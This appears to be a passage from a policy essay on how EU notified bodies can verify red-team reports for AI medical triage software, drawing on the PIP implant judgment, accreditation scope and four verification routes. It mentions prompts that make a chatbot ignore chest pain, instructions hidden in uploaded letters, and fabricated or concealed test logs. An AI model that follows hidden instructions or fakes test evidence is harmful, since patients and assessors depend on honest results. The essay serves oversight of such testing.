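Fabrication would be even easier in red-teaming. A language model could generate 1,500 plausible conversations in an afternoon, complete with timestamps and verdicts, so conversation logs alone are weak evidence that a test took place. An assessor can compare these logs with the model supplier's usage records and the product's server logs. Faking all of these consistently would be difficult, though a provider that controls its own servers could fake some of them. An accreditor could also check whether identical conversations appear in a laboratory's reports for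 different clients.

### The PIP breast implants

In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how far a notified body may rely on a manufacturer's papers. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed the company's quality system and made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. It never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant.

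Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

In February 2017 the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, and that national law determines when a patient can claim damages.

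Schmitt lost in Germany, where the courts found that TÜV Rheinland had no evidence that should have made it suspicious. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal looked at the same inspections and held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A notified body therefore can't be sure that a court will agree with it about what counted as a warning.

The judgment interpreted an older directive, and the current Medical Device Regulation is stricter. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples as part of it. The duty to follow up on doubts seems just as relevant to AI, since Annex VII of the AI Act also requires a notified body to do more when it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests.

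For an automated red-team report, reasons for doubt might include a request count that doesn't match the number of runs, several results just inside the limit, or a user's complaint about a failure that the tool supposedly couldn't produce. The seven unfiled runs already give the triage assessor one such reason. Even if those runs were trials, a notified body that accepted the next report on paper alone would struggle to argue later that it had no warning.

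### Which AI testing is accredited

The provider could avoid much of this by using a laboratory accredited for red-teaming language models, if it can find one. Accreditation for AI has begun, but its scope can be much narrower than the headlines suggest. In March, DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited the testing company for three kinds of biometric system: those that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories.

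In its announcement, DEKRA calls itself both the first accredited certification body and the "first laboratory accredited under the EU AI Act", although certification bodies and laboratories do different jobs under different standards. DEKRA doesn't name the standard or mention red teaming, so the announcement is no evidence that the accreditation covers attacks on a language model, let alone on a triage assistant.

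Some other laboratory may have a suitable accreditation under a broader heading, such as software or security testing, so an assessor has to read its scope. Under EA's 2020 rules, the scope of a body seeking notification must name the accreditation standard, the legislation, the assessment procedure, the group of products and the characteristics or specifications that the body assesses. For a red-team laboratory, a useful scope might read like this invented one:

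> The laboratory runs adversarial tests on medical software based on language models to check whether it discloses patient records or understates urgency. The tests use typed conversations of up to ten messages, in English and German. They follow laboratory method RT-04, and people review the judge's verdicts.

With a scope like this, an assessor can see that uploaded letters are outside it. "AI security testing" would leave the assessor guessing.

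Accreditors are still working out how to define scopes in better-established fields. EA reports that national bodies need to discuss and harmonise how they accredit laboratories for the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, particularly the scope of accreditation, and it held a workshop on this in April 2026. Those laboratories examine products such as chips and smartcards, which have had common evaluation methods for many years, so agreement on AI red-teaming will probably take longer.

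### Too few assessors, and the case against private ones

Notified bodies are fairly confident that they can assess AI. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper, points out that they have assessed AI in medical devices for years and expects the main difficulties to be administrative and legal. That experience should help with risk files and clinical evidence. But someone who can check an image classifier against confirmed diagnoses may not know how to find prompts that make a chatbot ignore chest pain.

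Notified bodies need good, independent data sets for their own tests, and Team-NB lists obtaining enough of them as a critical challenge. For red-teaming, notified bodies will also need secret attack goals and people with enough clinical knowledge to keep writing new ones.

Designation is slow too. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI devices. A new body also can't show how well it assesses clients until it has some, and it may need accreditation before it can take any. EA's 2020 rules let accreditors use simulated exercises instead, as long as they ensure the body issues no accredited certificates until they have watched it do a real assessment. A simulated product with planted weaknesses would work well here because the accreditor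 would know what a competent body should find.

When experts are scarce, the same people tend to work for both laboratories and certifiers. EA's *Question 48.15 ISO/IEC 17065* describes someone with contracts at one of each, who authorises the laboratory's results and then uses its reports to evaluate products for the certifier. The laboratory may be impartial towards its clients, but the certifier loses a second person's check on the results. Skilled red-teamers are scarce, so an assessor should ask who signed each report.

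Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The PIP and Grenfell cases lend some support to this criticism, since an outside organisation had been involved with PIP for years and an outside organisation had run the Grenfell fire tests.

The usual defence is that public authorities supervise the private bodies. In the EU, each national accreditation body is a non-profit with public powers that monitors the bodies it accredits. But accreditation doesn't change who pays those bodies. Medical-device notified bodies are outside this system, although other authorities supervise them. Replacing private bodies with public ones would remove the commercial pressure, but governments would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

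The objection is strongest when a certifier only reads what its client sends. A certifier that obtains some measurements of its own can still be too lenient, but an outsider can compare those measurements with the client's. So over the next few years, the choice of route probably matters more than whether the assessor is public or private.

### Four routes compared

The notified body has four main options for the triage provider's run of 300 goals. The times in the table are rough estimates for this invented case.

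| Route | Assessor's work | Likely delay | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a report from an accredited laboratory | 1 to 2 days | A few days, plus any wait for the laboratory | Untrained staff, poor records and unvalidated methods, within the accredited scope | Fabrication between the accreditor's visits; goals that miss the real danger |
| Witness the provider's run | 2 to 4 days | 1 to 2 weeks | A wrong version, changed settings and edited logs | A weak tool; rehearsal before the witness arrives |
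| Repeat a sample of the attacks | 2 to 4 days | About a week | Invented or altered results; a test copy that differs from the product | Attacks that the provider never tried |
| Run a separate test | 3 to 6 weeks | 2 to 4 months | The provider's choice of goals, tool and judge | The outside team's own mistakes and lack of product knowledge |

Accepting a report is the cheapest route, but it requires a laboratory whose scope matches the claim. A separate test gives the best protection against a provider that asked the wrong questions, and it is the only route likely to reveal a kind of attack that nobody at the provider thought of. However, the triage report expires every three months, and the cost of a separate test would be hard to justify that often.

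Witnessing and sampling cost about the same and cover different risks, so they work well together. The witness has a few specific jobs:

1. Before the run, confirm the product version, tool settings and model identifiers, and record a hash of the configuration.
2. Load the notified body's own goals just before the start, so that nobody can prepare for them.
3. Have the tool copy its logs to storage that the notified body controls while the run is in progress.
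4. Note every interruption and restart, with the reason.
5. Afterwards, choose at random which attacks to repeat.

An assessor can do nearly all of this remotely, and needn't watch every message.

An assessor is more likely to detect dishonesty with a larger sample. Suppose a provider conceals successful attacks on three of 300 goals. A random sample of 60 goals would include at least one of the three about 49% of the time, and a sample of 150 would do so about 88% of the time. The assessor would detect the concealment only if the attack worked again when repeated. Software sends the messages, so the larger sample mainly adds reading time.

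For the claim about emergencies, the triage assessor chooses to witness the run and then repeat half of it. No laboratory has offered a suitable scope, and the assessor cannot accept a report on paper because of the undisclosed runs. The new tool must first be tested on planted weaknesses of this kind, and it finds nine out of ten. In the witnessed run, the attacker model achieves none of the 300 goals, 100 of which the notified body wrote. The assessor then uses an ordinary patient account to repeat the attacks for 150 of the goals, and none succeeds.

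Two nurses read all 1,500 responses in case the judge missed any failures, and they find none. At a minute per response, this takes about 25 hours in total. The notified body accepts the report as evidence for the 1% claim, limited to typed conversations with version 3.4, and records why it trusted a test it didn't run.

The notified body chooses a separate test for uploaded letters because the provider's original tool missed most of the weaknesses planted there. Watching or repeating a run with that tool would miss the same kinds of weakness. The notified body hires two human testers for three weeks to hide instructions in letters, and waits for their findings before deciding on the application.
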